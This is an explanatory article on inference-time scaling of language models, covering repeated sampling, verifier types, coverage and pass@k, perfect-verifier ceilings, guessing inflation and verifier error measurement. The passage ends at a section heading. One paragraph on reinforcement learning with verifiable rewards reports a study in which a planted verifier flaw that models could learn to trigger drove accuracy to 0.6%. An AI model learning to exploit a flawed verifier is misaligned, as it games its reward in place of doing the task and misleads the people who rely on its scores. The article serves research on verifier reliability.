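# Verifier quality and generalisation in inference-time scaling of language models

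## Sampling many answers and choosing one

Inference-time scaling means using more computation when a language model answers a question, rather than during training. The simplest version is to ask the model the same question many times and submit one of its answers. The model that produces the answers is the generator, and each sampled answer, program, proof or agent run is a candidate. A verifier is anything that judges candidates, such as a suite of software tests, a program that checks formal proofs, or another language model. A verifier's quality is how reliably it separates correct candidates from wrong ones. Its generalisation is how far that reliability carries over to tasks and generators it was not tuned for.

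### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the logits into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. A different draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

How much the draws vary depends on a setting called temperature. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) sets out the standard scheme, in which the software divides each token's logit z by the temperature T and gives the token a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If there are only two possible tokens and their logits differ by 1, the software picks the one with the higher logit 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. At T = 0 it always picks that token.

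Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how temperature affects accuracy. They tested four open models of up to 20 billion parameters, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. Either the model was right at temperature zero and its success rate fell as the temperature rose, or it was wrong at temperature zero and its success rate rose to a peak at some positive temperature, then fell. If a model is wrong at temperature zero, asking again at that temperature rarely helps, so repeated sampling uses a positive temperature.

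I say "mostly" because temperature zero is less repeatable than it sounds.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) reports that a large Qwen model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 answers. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because the servers process requests in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding.

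### What the extra computation buys

Repeated sampling uses computation to generate complete new attempts. These can run in parallel, and a mistake in one does not carry over into another. In sequential revision, the model uses the computation to criticise and rewrite a single attempt. In longer reasoning, the model also makes one attempt, but it writes more intermediate steps before answering.

Longer reasoning helps up to a point. In Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on competition mathematics rose with the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens. The same post reports a score of 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using the equivalent of 256 parallel samples and a learned scoring model. *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025) reports that accuracy does not keep rising as a single line of reasoning grows, and recommends splitting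 the same token budget over several independent attempts and taking a vote.

Revision can also spoil a correct answer. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) write the gain in accuracy as (1 − p)r − pd, where p is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d is the share of correct answers that it spoils. With r at 20% and d at 10%, a model that starts at 60% accuracy gains 2 points, while one that starts at 80% loses 4. In their tests on two low-cost reasoning models, one round of critique and revision raised average accuracy by 0.8 points in mathematics and lowered it by 0.5 points in programming. On tasks that involve operating apps, periodic self-review cut one model's successes from 78 to 55 out of 160.

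Repeated sampling has a limit there too, since an agent that has already sent an email cannot discard that attempt and try again. Where attempts can be discarded, the method has reached consumer products. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) describes a Google service that explores several hypotheses in parallel.

### Ways to judge a candidate

Two small problems show how verifiers differ. The arithmetic problem is to find the cost of 18 pencils when three cost two dollars (the answer is $12). The coding problem is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list.

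A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of a formal language such as Lean. For the pencils, someone first has to put the problem into that language, say as 18 ÷ 3 × 2 = 12. For the function, the formal statement would be that, for every non-empty list, the output belongs to the list and no element exceeds the output. The checker's guarantee covers only the formal statement. If the translator had written 18 × 3 ÷ 2 = 27, the checker would have accepted a proof of that too. Gupta and Joshi (2026) make the same point about Lean in general in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors.

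Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Suppose the tests check that the function returns 9 for [3, 9, 4] and 7 for [7]. A program that starts its running maximum at zero passes both but returns 0 instead of −2 for [−5, −2]. The pencil problem has no such tests, though an experimenter who knows the answer can compare each candidate with it. However, a checker that compares text may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2".

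A reward model is trained to give a candidate a numerical score. A judge is a general language model prompted to assess the candidate. A generative verifier is trained to write out a check before giving its verdict. All three work on both the pencils and the function without needing a formal statement or tests, but they can be wrong about any candidate.

Verifiers also differ in what they evaluate. An outcome verifier judges the finished answer, while a process verifier judges each step or partial answer. Given the solution "18 × 3 = 54, 54 ÷ 2 = 27", a process verifier can mark the first step as the mistake. Judging steps well is harder over a long solution, and *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that process verifiers built on language models may be unreliable on complex problems.

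A perfect verifier, also called an oracle, never makes mistakes. Researchers simulate one on benchmarks by checking the model's answers against the known correct answers, so users can't do the same for questions without an answer key.

### Accepting a candidate and ranking candidates

A system can use one of three rules to choose which answer to submit. Accept-or-reject selection submits a candidate that the verifier passes. Best-of-N submits the candidate with the highest verifier score among N. Majority voting submits the most frequent final answer and needs no separate verifier, because it relies on agreement between candidates. It suits the pencils problem better than the function problem, because two correct programs seldom match character for character.

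Take ten invented candidates for the pencil problem, three of them correct, with scores from an imaginary reward model:

| Final answer | Number of candidates | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| $12 (correct) | 3 | 0.81, 0.74, 0.38 |
| $27 | 4 | 0.66, 0.45, 0.41, 0.30 |
| $36 | 2 | 0.88, 0.22 |
| $6 | 1 | 0.15 |

Majority voting submits $27 because four candidates inverted the price in the same way. Best-of-N submits $36 because one candidate with that answer scored 0.88, the highest score. Accept-or-reject selection with a pass mark of 0.5 accepts four candidates, two correct and two wrong, so if the candidates arrive in random order, the first to pass is correct half the time. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) also lists a strategy that combines voting with scoring. Adding up the scores for each answer gives $12 a total of 1.93 and $27 a total of 1.82, so here the combined strategy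 narrowly selects the correct answer.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, distinguish verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate on its own, from ranking, which picks the best of several. They acknowledge that the boundary is often unclear, and setting a pass mark turns any scoring model into a verifier. Ranking requires only that the scores put the candidates for one problem in the right order, so a reward model that scores every attempt at a hard problem below 0.3 may still rank them well. However, a ranker returns an answer even when every candidate is wrong. Verification requires a standard that holds from one problem to the next, but it lets the system keep sampling until a candidate passes and submit nothing if none does.

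### Coverage and selection

Whatever the rule, a system that submits one of its candidates can succeed only if a correct candidate exists. Yang and colleagues write this as an identity:

success = (chance that a correct candidate exists) × (chance that a correct candidate is chosen when one exists)

Over a set of problems, the first factor is coverage (also called pass@k), the share of problems for which at least one of k candidates is correct.

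In the pencil pool three of the ten candidates are correct, so the first factor is 1 and success depends only on the choice. A random pick succeeds with probability 0.3, the accept-or-reject rule with 0.5 and a perfect verifier with 1. Majority voting and best-of-N both choose a wrong answer. Before sampling, the first factor is less than 1 because all ten candidates could be wrong. If each has an independent 30% chance of being correct, at least one is correct about 97% of the time, and a rule that chooses correctly in half of those cases succeeds 0.97 × 0.5 ≈ 49% of the time.

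Drawing more samples directly raises only the first factor, the chance that at least one candidate is correct. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives an example in which each candidate is correct 10% of the time and the selector succeeds on 88% of the problems that have a correct candidate. The overall success rate is 57% with ten candidates and 87.5% with fifty, and it can't exceed 88% however many candidates are drawn. Holding the 88% fixed is optimistic, because extra wrong candidates can also make the selector more likely to miss a correct one. Even a perfect verifier can't help if the generator never produces a correct answer.

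Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) showed in *Large Language Monkeys* that coverage can rise substantially with little gain in the accuracy of the chosen answers. On a sample of problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, they raised the number of candidates from a small Llama model from 100 to 10,000 per problem. Coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the best accuracy from majority voting or reward models rose from 40.50% to 41.41%.

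The gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it persists in newer models. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-Next-80B produce three answers to each of 60 mathematics problems and then pick one. At least one answer was correct for 38 problems (63% coverage), and the model picked a correct answer for 30 of those (79% selection). Its overall success rate was therefore 50%, slightly below the 31 problems it solved with a single attempt. In *ScaleDiag* (2026), a study of models that must find the right point to click on a screen, 23.1% of the model-and-item pairs had both correct and incorrect samples. Choosing the most central of the sampled points, a geometric analogue of majority voting, changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 percentage points. Correct points often appeared only once or twice among eight samples, so a rule that favours the majority misses them.

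Sometimes the second factor is low because the judge fails to return a valid choice. On 100 programming problems, the model GLM-5 produced a correct program for 88 but submitted one for 55, and in 27 of the 33 lost cases the judge had returned no valid choice. Across five models and 500 attempts, using the judge's choices gave 376 correct submissions. Submitting the first available program whenever the judge failed to name one raised that to 437. Replacing the judge with a rule that chose the program passing the most examples in the problem statement raised it to 453, out of a possible 457 for any selection rule. So 61 of the 77 extra successes could have come from handling the judge's failures properly, and the other 16 came from better selection.

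*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) compares selectors by the share of the gap between single-attempt accuracy and coverage that each one recovers. With the printed examples, GLM-5 solved 66 problems on a single attempt and 87 with selection. Coverage was 88, so the selector recovered 21 of the 22 problems in the gap, or 95%. Qwen3-Next's recovery in mathematics was negative, meaning that selection was less accurate than a single attempt.

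### Counting a verifier's errors

The accept-or-reject verdicts on the ten pencil candidates fit in a small table:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The true positive rate is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, here 2/3 or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts, 2/7 or 29%. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, 2/4 or 50%. (Brown and colleagues use "precision" more loosely, for how often one can identify the correct samples in a collection.)

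The true and false positive rates each describe one row of the table, while precision uses both rows and so depends on how many candidates are correct. On a harder problem with 3 correct candidates and 70 wrong ones, the same verifier, at the same rates, accepts 2 correct candidates and 20 wrong ones, and its precision drops to 9%.

When a system samples until a candidate passes, accepting a wrong candidate is usually a more serious error than rejecting a correct one, because it ends the search with a wrong answer. After rejecting a correct candidate, the system usually only has to draw another sample, as Stroebl and colleagues point out.

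Verifier errors also affect training. Developers now train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a problem, a verifier scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow this process down. In one experiment, a Qwen model reached 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark when researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far worse. When researchers planted a flaw that rewarded wrong answers that contained the keyword "python", accuracy on a set of arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training.

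## Estimating the highest attainable score with a perfect verifier

A developer can find out how much a perfect verifier would improve accuracy before building one, and the gain is sometimes very small. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) recommends doing this with a small audit on problems with known answers. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, an audit of 594 observations showed that a perfect selector would add only 3.03 percentage points to single-attempt accuracy. The same audit predicted that using a language model to choose among candidate answers would do more harm than good.

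The audit produces a ceiling, which is the score a system would get if it submitted a correct candidate whenever it had one. This score is the coverage of the candidate pool.

### From samples to a ceiling

The developer draws N candidates for each problem, using the planned system's model, prompt and temperature, and checks each candidate against the known answer or, for code, against hidden tests. Coverage is the fraction of problems with at least one correct candidate. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a study of financial reasoning, computed its ceiling only after freezing every output and did not use it to tune the system, because the calculation uses the answer key.

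Usually the developer also wants the ceiling for smaller budgets, say five candidates out of the ten already drawn. Looking at the first five would work, but the result would depend heavily on which five came first. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex, instead average over every possible choice of k candidates. If c of the N candidates for a problem are correct, then

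pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k candidates picked from the N are all wrong. Coverage is the average of pass@k over the problems.

If c = 2 of N = 10 candidates are correct, 56 of the 252 ways to choose k = 5 candidates miss both correct ones, so pass@5 = 1 − 56/252 = 0.778. If fewer than k candidates are wrong, every choice includes a correct one and pass@k is 1. The binomial coefficients become unwieldy for large N, so it is easier to multiply (1 − k/i) for each i from N − c + 1 to N and subtract the product from 1. In the example, this also gives 1 − (4/9 × 5/10) = 0.778.

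Chen and colleagues show that substituting the observed success rate, c/N, for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average. Suppose the true success rate is 20%, so that the true pass@5 is 0.672. Ten samples will contain two correct candidates on average, but a low count, such as zero, pulls the estimate down by more than an equally high count, such as four, pushes it up. Over many repetitions, the estimate therefore averages 0.594. The formula with binomial coefficients averages 0.672, although either estimate may be closer on any single repetition.

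A model's average accuracy does not determine its coverage. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt with one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a single-attempt accuracy of 50%, but with five attempts the first reaches 97% coverage while the second stays at 50%.

The measured ceiling also depends on the sampling temperature. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was the best temperature for one attempt and 0.8 the best for 100, because higher temperatures give more varied candidates. A developer who measures the ceiling at a temperature tuned for single attempts will underestimate it.

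The same paper has an early example of both the highest score a perfect verifier could reach and the score from a practical selection method. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, a version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, at least one program was correct for 77.5% of the problems. Selecting the sample with the highest average log-probability under the model solved 44.5%.

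### How coverage grows

In 2024 Brown and colleagues applied the method with many more candidates per problem. They used five tasks: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), the harder MATH problems, formal proofs in Lean (MiniF2F-MATH), competitive programming (CodeContests) and fixes for real issues in software repositories (SWE-bench Lite). On the first four they drew 10,000 candidates per problem from two Llama-3 models. On SWE-bench Lite each attempt is an entire agent run, so they stopped at 250 attempts per problem.

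DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250 attempts, counting an issue as resolved if any attempt passed the benchmark's own test suite, which served as the verifier. The best single-attempt system of the time resolved 43%. Someone with a new bug report usually has no tests for the fix yet, so the score they can achieve is lower than 56%.

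Coverage rose smoothly on all five tasks, and for most of the curves Brown and colleagues found a reasonable fit with

coverage ≈ exp(a·k^b)

where k is the number of samples and a and b are fitted constants, both negative when coverage is rising towards 100%. The two SWE-bench figures are enough for a rough version. At k = 1 the formula reduces to exp(a), so a = ln 0.159 ≈ −1.84, and matching 56% at k = 250 requires b ≈ −0.21. That curve predicts 27% for five attempts. Brown and colleagues measured 29.62%. The fit is less good elsewhere, most visibly for the smaller Llama model on Lean proofs.

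The shape of the curve depends largely on how difficulty varies among problems. A problem with success rate p takes about 1/p attempts to solve, so going from 10 to 100 attempts mostly adds problems with success rates between 10% and 1%, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds those between 1% and 0.1%. If a benchmark has about as many problems in each band, every tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of points. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) explains the shape more formally, using a statistical model based on memorisation in which a measure of the remaining error falls as a power of the number of attempts.

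Extrapolating the fitted curve is risky. With b negative it always reaches 100% eventually, but all eight models of the Pythia family scored zero on CodeContests even after 10,000 samples. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* derives the limit properly. Let q(x) be the chance that one candidate for problem x is correct. Coverage at k is the average of 1 − (1 − q(x))^k over the problems, and as k grows it approaches 1 − P(q(x) = 0), the share of problems that the generator has any chance of solving. (Strictly speaking, a model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every text some probability. A chance of one in a trillion is zero for any real budget.)

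Some recent curves flatten early. In the same paper, GPT-5.4 nano resolved 67.0% of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set, with a single run. Eight runs included a correct patch for 79.0% of the issues, and sixteen runs for 79.2%, a gain of one issue. The paper's selector, which had no access to the hidden tests, reached 76.4% with eight runs. About 105 of the 118 issues it missed had no correct patch among the eight runs, so a better verifier would not have helped with them. More runs might still solve some of them, because an issue with a 1% success rate per run has an 85% chance of remaining unsolved after sixteen runs.

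In Brown and colleagues' MATH results, by contrast, a perfect verifier would have scored far higher than any of the selection methods they tested. With 10,000 samples for each of 128 problems, the small Llama model produced at least one correct answer for 126 problems, but the best selection method chose a correct answer for only 53. They tried majority voting, best-of-N with a reward model that scored highly on a public leaderboard for reasoning, and a vote weighted by that model's scores. The success rates of all three methods levelled off at around 100 samples per problem.

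### Eight tasks and nine models

Most of this early work was on mathematics and code. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covered eight tasks. Three were AIME (a school mathematics competition), the olympiad-level Omni-MATH, and GPQA. The others were calendar planning, questions about mazes, questions about maps, and two classic computer science problems. These were 3SAT, in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, and the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

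The researchers tested four conventional models, including GPT-4o, and five reasoning models trained to write long intermediate working, including OpenAI's o1. They generally ran each model five times per question. Their "best-of-5" score is coverage at k = 5, which assumes a perfect verifier and does not use a reward model's scores.

Their main comparison is the "conventional-to-reasoning gap", which is the highest average single-attempt score of any model minus the lowest best-of-5 score. A small gap suggests that an ordinary model with an excellent verifier could nearly match the best reasoning model. The gap was 3.5 points on GPQA and 5.5 on the map questions, but about 20 on the mazes and almost 35 on the travelling-salesman problem. On the last two, five attempts with perfect selection fell far short, and the generator itself had to be better. Perfect selection also improved the reasoning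 models' scores on every benchmark.

For two tasks, the researchers also allowed up to 256 parallel calls to GPT-4o. With a perfect verifier, GPT-4o's score on 100 easy travelling-salesman problems rose from 42% to 95%, close to o1's, but its score on 100 hard ones did not rise significantly. On the 2025 AIME problems, the score rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of calls. These models are now old, so the percentages are of historical interest, but the coverage formula predicts the contrast between easy and hard problems. If the success rate on a hard problem is one in a million, 256 attempts make no visible difference to the score.

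Balachandran and colleagues conclude that the field needs "improved and generalizable verifiers". They argue that because perfect selection helped every model on every task, a verifier that worked across tasks would be widely useful. The experiments show that correct answers were available to select, but not how hard it would be to recognise them. That difficulty differs greatly between the two computer-science tasks. Anyone can check a proposed 3SAT solution by substituting the values into the formula. Checking that a route is the shortest possible is as hard as finding the shortest route, and the researchers got their answer key by trying every route. A fast program could therefore reach the highest attainable score for proposed 3SAT solutions, while a fully reliable verifier for the travelling-salesman problem would have to solve the problem itself.

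### Ceilings that pool several systems

Some of the highest ceilings combine runs from many systems. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) report a ceiling of 98.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of long tasks that agents carry out in a command-line shell. They pooled the runs of every system on the public leaderboard and counted a task as solved if any run had solved it. For five runs of GPT-5.5 in a single agent framework, the ceiling was 92.1%. Their verifier reached 86.5% on those five runs, compared with 83.1% for a single run.

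Pooling made a similar difference elsewhere. In *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on configuring deployment environments, the best of seven agents resolved 75.0% of tasks, and the seven together resolved 92.6%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* examined very hard mathematics problems in October 2025. Coverage over 32 runs of GPT-5 seemed to level off below 50%, and adding every other model run Epoch had on file raised it to 57%. Later models could exceed these ceilings.

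| Benchmark | Source | Candidates in the pool | Single attempt | Ceiling | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Brown and colleagues | 250 runs of one model | 15.9% | 56% | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* | 8 runs of one model | 67.0% | 79.0% | 76.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Kwok and colleagues | 1 run from each of 3 models | 76.1% (mean) | 84.4% | 78.2% |
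| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Kwok and colleagues | 5 runs of one system | 83.1% | 92.1% | 86.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Kwok and colleagues | the whole leaderboard | – | 98.9% | – |
| FDE-Bench | *FDE-Bench* | 7 agents | 75.0% (best) | 92.6% | – |

A pooled ceiling is right for a developer who intends to run all the systems and choose among their outputs, but too high for anyone else. It also mixes two effects, since a pool of seven agents has both more attempts and more varied abilities than a single run of the best agent. Comparing the pool with the same number of runs of the best agent would separate these effects. In FDE-Bench, that would mean repeated runs of Gemini-3.6-Flash, and some of the 17.6-point difference would probably disappear. When programs are marked using tests, a bigger pool also gives wrong programs more chances to pass the tests, which is the reason for the limit that Stroebl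 and colleagues derive for resampling.

### How guessing inflates a ceiling

With a perfect verifier, a lucky guess counts as much as a worked solution. Five independent random guesses at a four-option question have a 1 − (3/4)^5 ≈ 76% chance of including the right answer.

Three of Balachandran and colleagues' eight tasks (GPQA, the mazes and the maps) are multiple choice. The best reasoning models scored between 76% and 78% on GPQA with one attempt, so the gap of 3.5 points puts GPT-4o's best-of-5 score at around 74%. Five random guesses per question would score about as well. GPT-4o was presumably not guessing blindly, and a model that keeps returning to the same wrong option has lower coverage than one that guesses at random. But we cannot tell from the ceiling alone how much of the 74% came from knowledge. The small gap on GPQA is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o needed only a better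 verifier to match the reasoning models.

Open-ended questions can have the same problem. The smallest travelling-salesman problems in the benchmark have six cities. If distances are the same in both directions, there are 60 different round trips, and 256 random guesses would include the shortest about 99% of the time. With ten cities there are 181,440 round trips, and the same number of guesses would include the shortest only about 0.1% of the time. So the rise from 42% to 95% on the easy set is much harder to explain by random guessing if its graphs had close to ten cities.

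Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, tested the effect on Brown and colleagues' MATH data. Their baseline uses no model and submits the k most frequent answers in the benchmark's training set to every problem. With 1,000 guesses, it covers 73% of the problems, while Llama-3-70B covers 97% with 1,000 samples. Ten Llama samples followed by 990 baseline guesses cover 91%, so the first ten samples account for 18 points of the model's 24-point advantage over guessing.

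They suggest rescaling coverage so that the guessing baseline sits at zero:

(model coverage − baseline coverage) / (1 − baseline coverage)

For Llama-3-70B at 1,000 samples, this ratio is 0.24/0.27, or 0.89. It is negative for every Pythia model. Brown and colleagues found that Pythia-160M went from 0.27% on MATH with one sample to 57% with 10,000. This is weaker evidence of hidden ability than it looks, because the stock list scores higher with only 1,000 guesses. The list is a demanding baseline because it never repeats a guess, while a sampled model often does. It has no obvious counterpart for long programs or formal proofs, where a list of common answers is useless.

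Dragoi and colleagues found an extreme case in a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 distinct values. Given 8,192 attempts, the untuned Qwen model they started from reached 100% coverage. Uniform guessing among 30 values would reach 97% after 100. Their remedy is a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of the candidates are correct. Writing G(τ) for that share, they prove that

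pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ

pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all reliability levels, and the weights shift towards zero as k grows. The mean reliability level under these weights is 1/(k + 1), so pass@100 mostly reflects whether a model can solve problems about 1% of the time.

The two measures can rank models differently. On a harder version of the probability problems, the starting model overtook the versions trained with reinforcement learning in coverage at large k. Across five such tasks, though, it solved an average of only 1.10% of problems with at least 80% reliability, compared with 11.98% for a version trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. Cover@τ is therefore useful alongside the ceiling when building a verifier, because it measures how many problems have a reasonable supply of correct candidates.

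Other researchers avoid settings where lucky guesses can inflate coverage. *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, leaves purely multiple-choice benchmarks out of its coverage curves. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32, on the grounds that a larger k gives flawed reasoning more chances to produce the correct answer.

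### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Brown and colleagues took 35 GSM8K problems, read three of the small Llama model's solutions to each, all with correct final answers, and judged whether the reasoning was sound.

| Share of the model's samples that were correct | Solutions read | Sound reasoning | Faulty reasoning | Answer key wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
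| 25–75% | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 105 solutions, 96 (91%) were sound. This helps verifiers, because the working contains something to check. Yona and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they read ten solutions to MATH problems in which Pythia-12B had reached the right answer. Nine contained faulty reasoning. In one, about two cyclists riding towards each other, the model set up an equation with no basis in the question and happened to arrive at the correct answer, 5 miles.

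The two checks are consistent if lucky answers are mainly a problem for models that are too weak for the task, since Llama could solve most of GSM8K and Pythia could solve very little of MATH. However, the top row of the table, where correct answers are rare, is the one that matters for large budgets, and it covers only five problems, one of which has a wrong answer key. GSM8K is also easier than MATH, so the table does not establish how many of the 126 MATH problems the small Llama model really solved.

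For a user who needs only the number, a correct answer reached by luck is as good as any other. But a careful verifier that checks the working would reject the cyclist solution, and would then score below the ceiling even though the rejection was correct.

### Revision and critics that know the answer

Coverage is an upper limit on the score only for systems that submit one of the sampled candidates. A system that revises its answers can produce one that isn't in the original pool, so it can in principle score above the pool's coverage.

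Balachandran and colleagues simulated this too. After a wrong answer, a critic commented on the attempt and the model tried again, with up to 32 calls for GPT-4o. On the easy travelling-salesman problems, GPT-4o used its calls more efficiently this way than in parallel. On AIME, parallel sampling worked better, perhaps because GPT-4o was its own critic and was worse at finding flaws in mathematical arguments. The stronger o1 benefited more from feedback than from parallel attempts.

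But the critic knew the correct answer. It was told not to reveal it, but the model got another turn only when it was wrong, so the loop stopped at the first correct answer, just as it would with a perfect verifier. The feedback also narrows the search. On a four-option question, a model that can rule out three options already marked wrong is certain to be right by its fourth attempt, whereas four independent random guesses include the correct answer 68% of the time.

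These results therefore give a second kind of upper limit, for revision with perfect feedback. The gains can be far smaller when the critic has no answer key, as Yang and colleagues found when they tested revision.

### What a report of a ceiling should disclose

*Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* calls the distance between single-attempt accuracy and the ceiling a joint property of the task, model, prompt, temperature and sampling configuration. A report should state all of these, and a reader should also expect to find:

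- The number of candidates per problem, and any exceptions. Balachandran and colleagues note that Gemini 2.0 Pro had only four runs on the mazes and maps, so its "best-of-5" there is really coverage at k = 4.
- Which systems contributed, with the single-attempt score of the best one. In Kwok and colleagues' three-model pool for SWE-bench Verified, selection gained 2.1 points over the average model but 1.4 over Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the three.
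- How the candidates were marked, since faulty tests and answer keys can move a ceiling in either direction.
- The score of a guesser with the same number of attempts, wherever the set of plausible answers is small.
- The number of problems. AIME 2025 has 30, so each one is worth 3.3 points, and a coverage of 60% has a standard error of about 9 points.
- Whether a critic, a stopping rule or any tuning made use of the answer key.
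- The score of a selection method that works without the answer key, on the same candidates.

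## Measuring a real verifier's errors

The ceiling assumes a verifier that never makes mistakes. A developer can measure a real verifier's errors by running it on candidates whose correctness is already known and counting how many it misjudges.

### Running a labelled pilot

To measure a verifier's errors, the developer can reuse the labelled candidates from the ceiling audit and record the verifier's verdict or score on each one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calls this a pilot and typically uses 8 to 64 candidates per problem.

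In one of that paper's data sets, eight language models judged answers by Llama-3.1-70B to 500 problems from MATH. On average, they accepted 93.1% of the correct answers, but also 50.7% of the wrong ones.

Several candidates per problem are necessary because a selector chooses among answers to the same question. Only a problem with at least one correct and one wrong candidate tests how well it chooses. If the generator solves a hard problem 5% of the time, eight candidates have a 34% chance of including a correct one, and 64 candidates have a 96% chance.

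Small pilots give rough estimates of a verifier's errors. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, judge 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions to logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. It did this before and after a round of training on its own verdicts.

| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
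|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26 of 50 (52%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |
| After training | 31 of 50 (62%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |

Each percentage has a standard error of 5 to 7 points. The false positive rate fell by 24 points, which is 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so the drop is probably not due to chance. The true positive rate rose by 10 points, about one standard error, which could easily be due to chance. Qi and colleagues call the true positive rate the bottleneck in this kind of training, but their counts are stronger evidence of a drop in false positives than of a rise in true positives.

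Candidates for the same problem tend to be similar, so adding problems usually improves the estimates more than adding candidates per problem. When Iyengar split 140 programming problems into random halves, the same system's success rate differed between the halves by several percentage points.

The candidates should also come from the generator that the system will use. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, as judged by the stricter HumanEval+ tests. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models also accepted more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the pass mark for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the number fell to 9 of 19, about what would be expected by chance. So a scoring model may need only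 a new pass mark when the generator changes, an adjustment that isn't possible with a test suite.

### ROC curves

A verifier that gives scores has a different pair of error rates at each pass mark. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows them all, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis.

Suppose five candidates for one problem score 0.9 (correct), 0.8 (wrong), 0.6 (correct), 0.4 (wrong) and 0.2 (wrong). With a pass mark above 0.9, the verifier accepts nothing, so the curve starts in the bottom left corner. Lowering the mark past 0.9 admits one of the two correct candidates, so the curve rises by a half. Lowering it past 0.8 admits one of the three wrong ones, so the curve moves right by a third. Lowering it past 0.6 admits the other correct one, so the curve rises by another half and reaches the top. The last two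 candidates are wrong, so the curve runs right along the top edge to the top right corner.

The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises it in one number. Here the area is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6, or 0.83. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has six such pairs, and the correct candidate scores higher in five of them. A perfect verifier has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

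The best pass mark for a verifier depends on how many attempts the system makes. Iyengar examined agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, using a language model to estimate whether each patch (a proposed code change) was correct without running it. With one run per issue, a pass mark of 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected good patches and the system had no second attempt. A strict pass mark only made sense with four or more runs.

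### Separating candidates for the same problem

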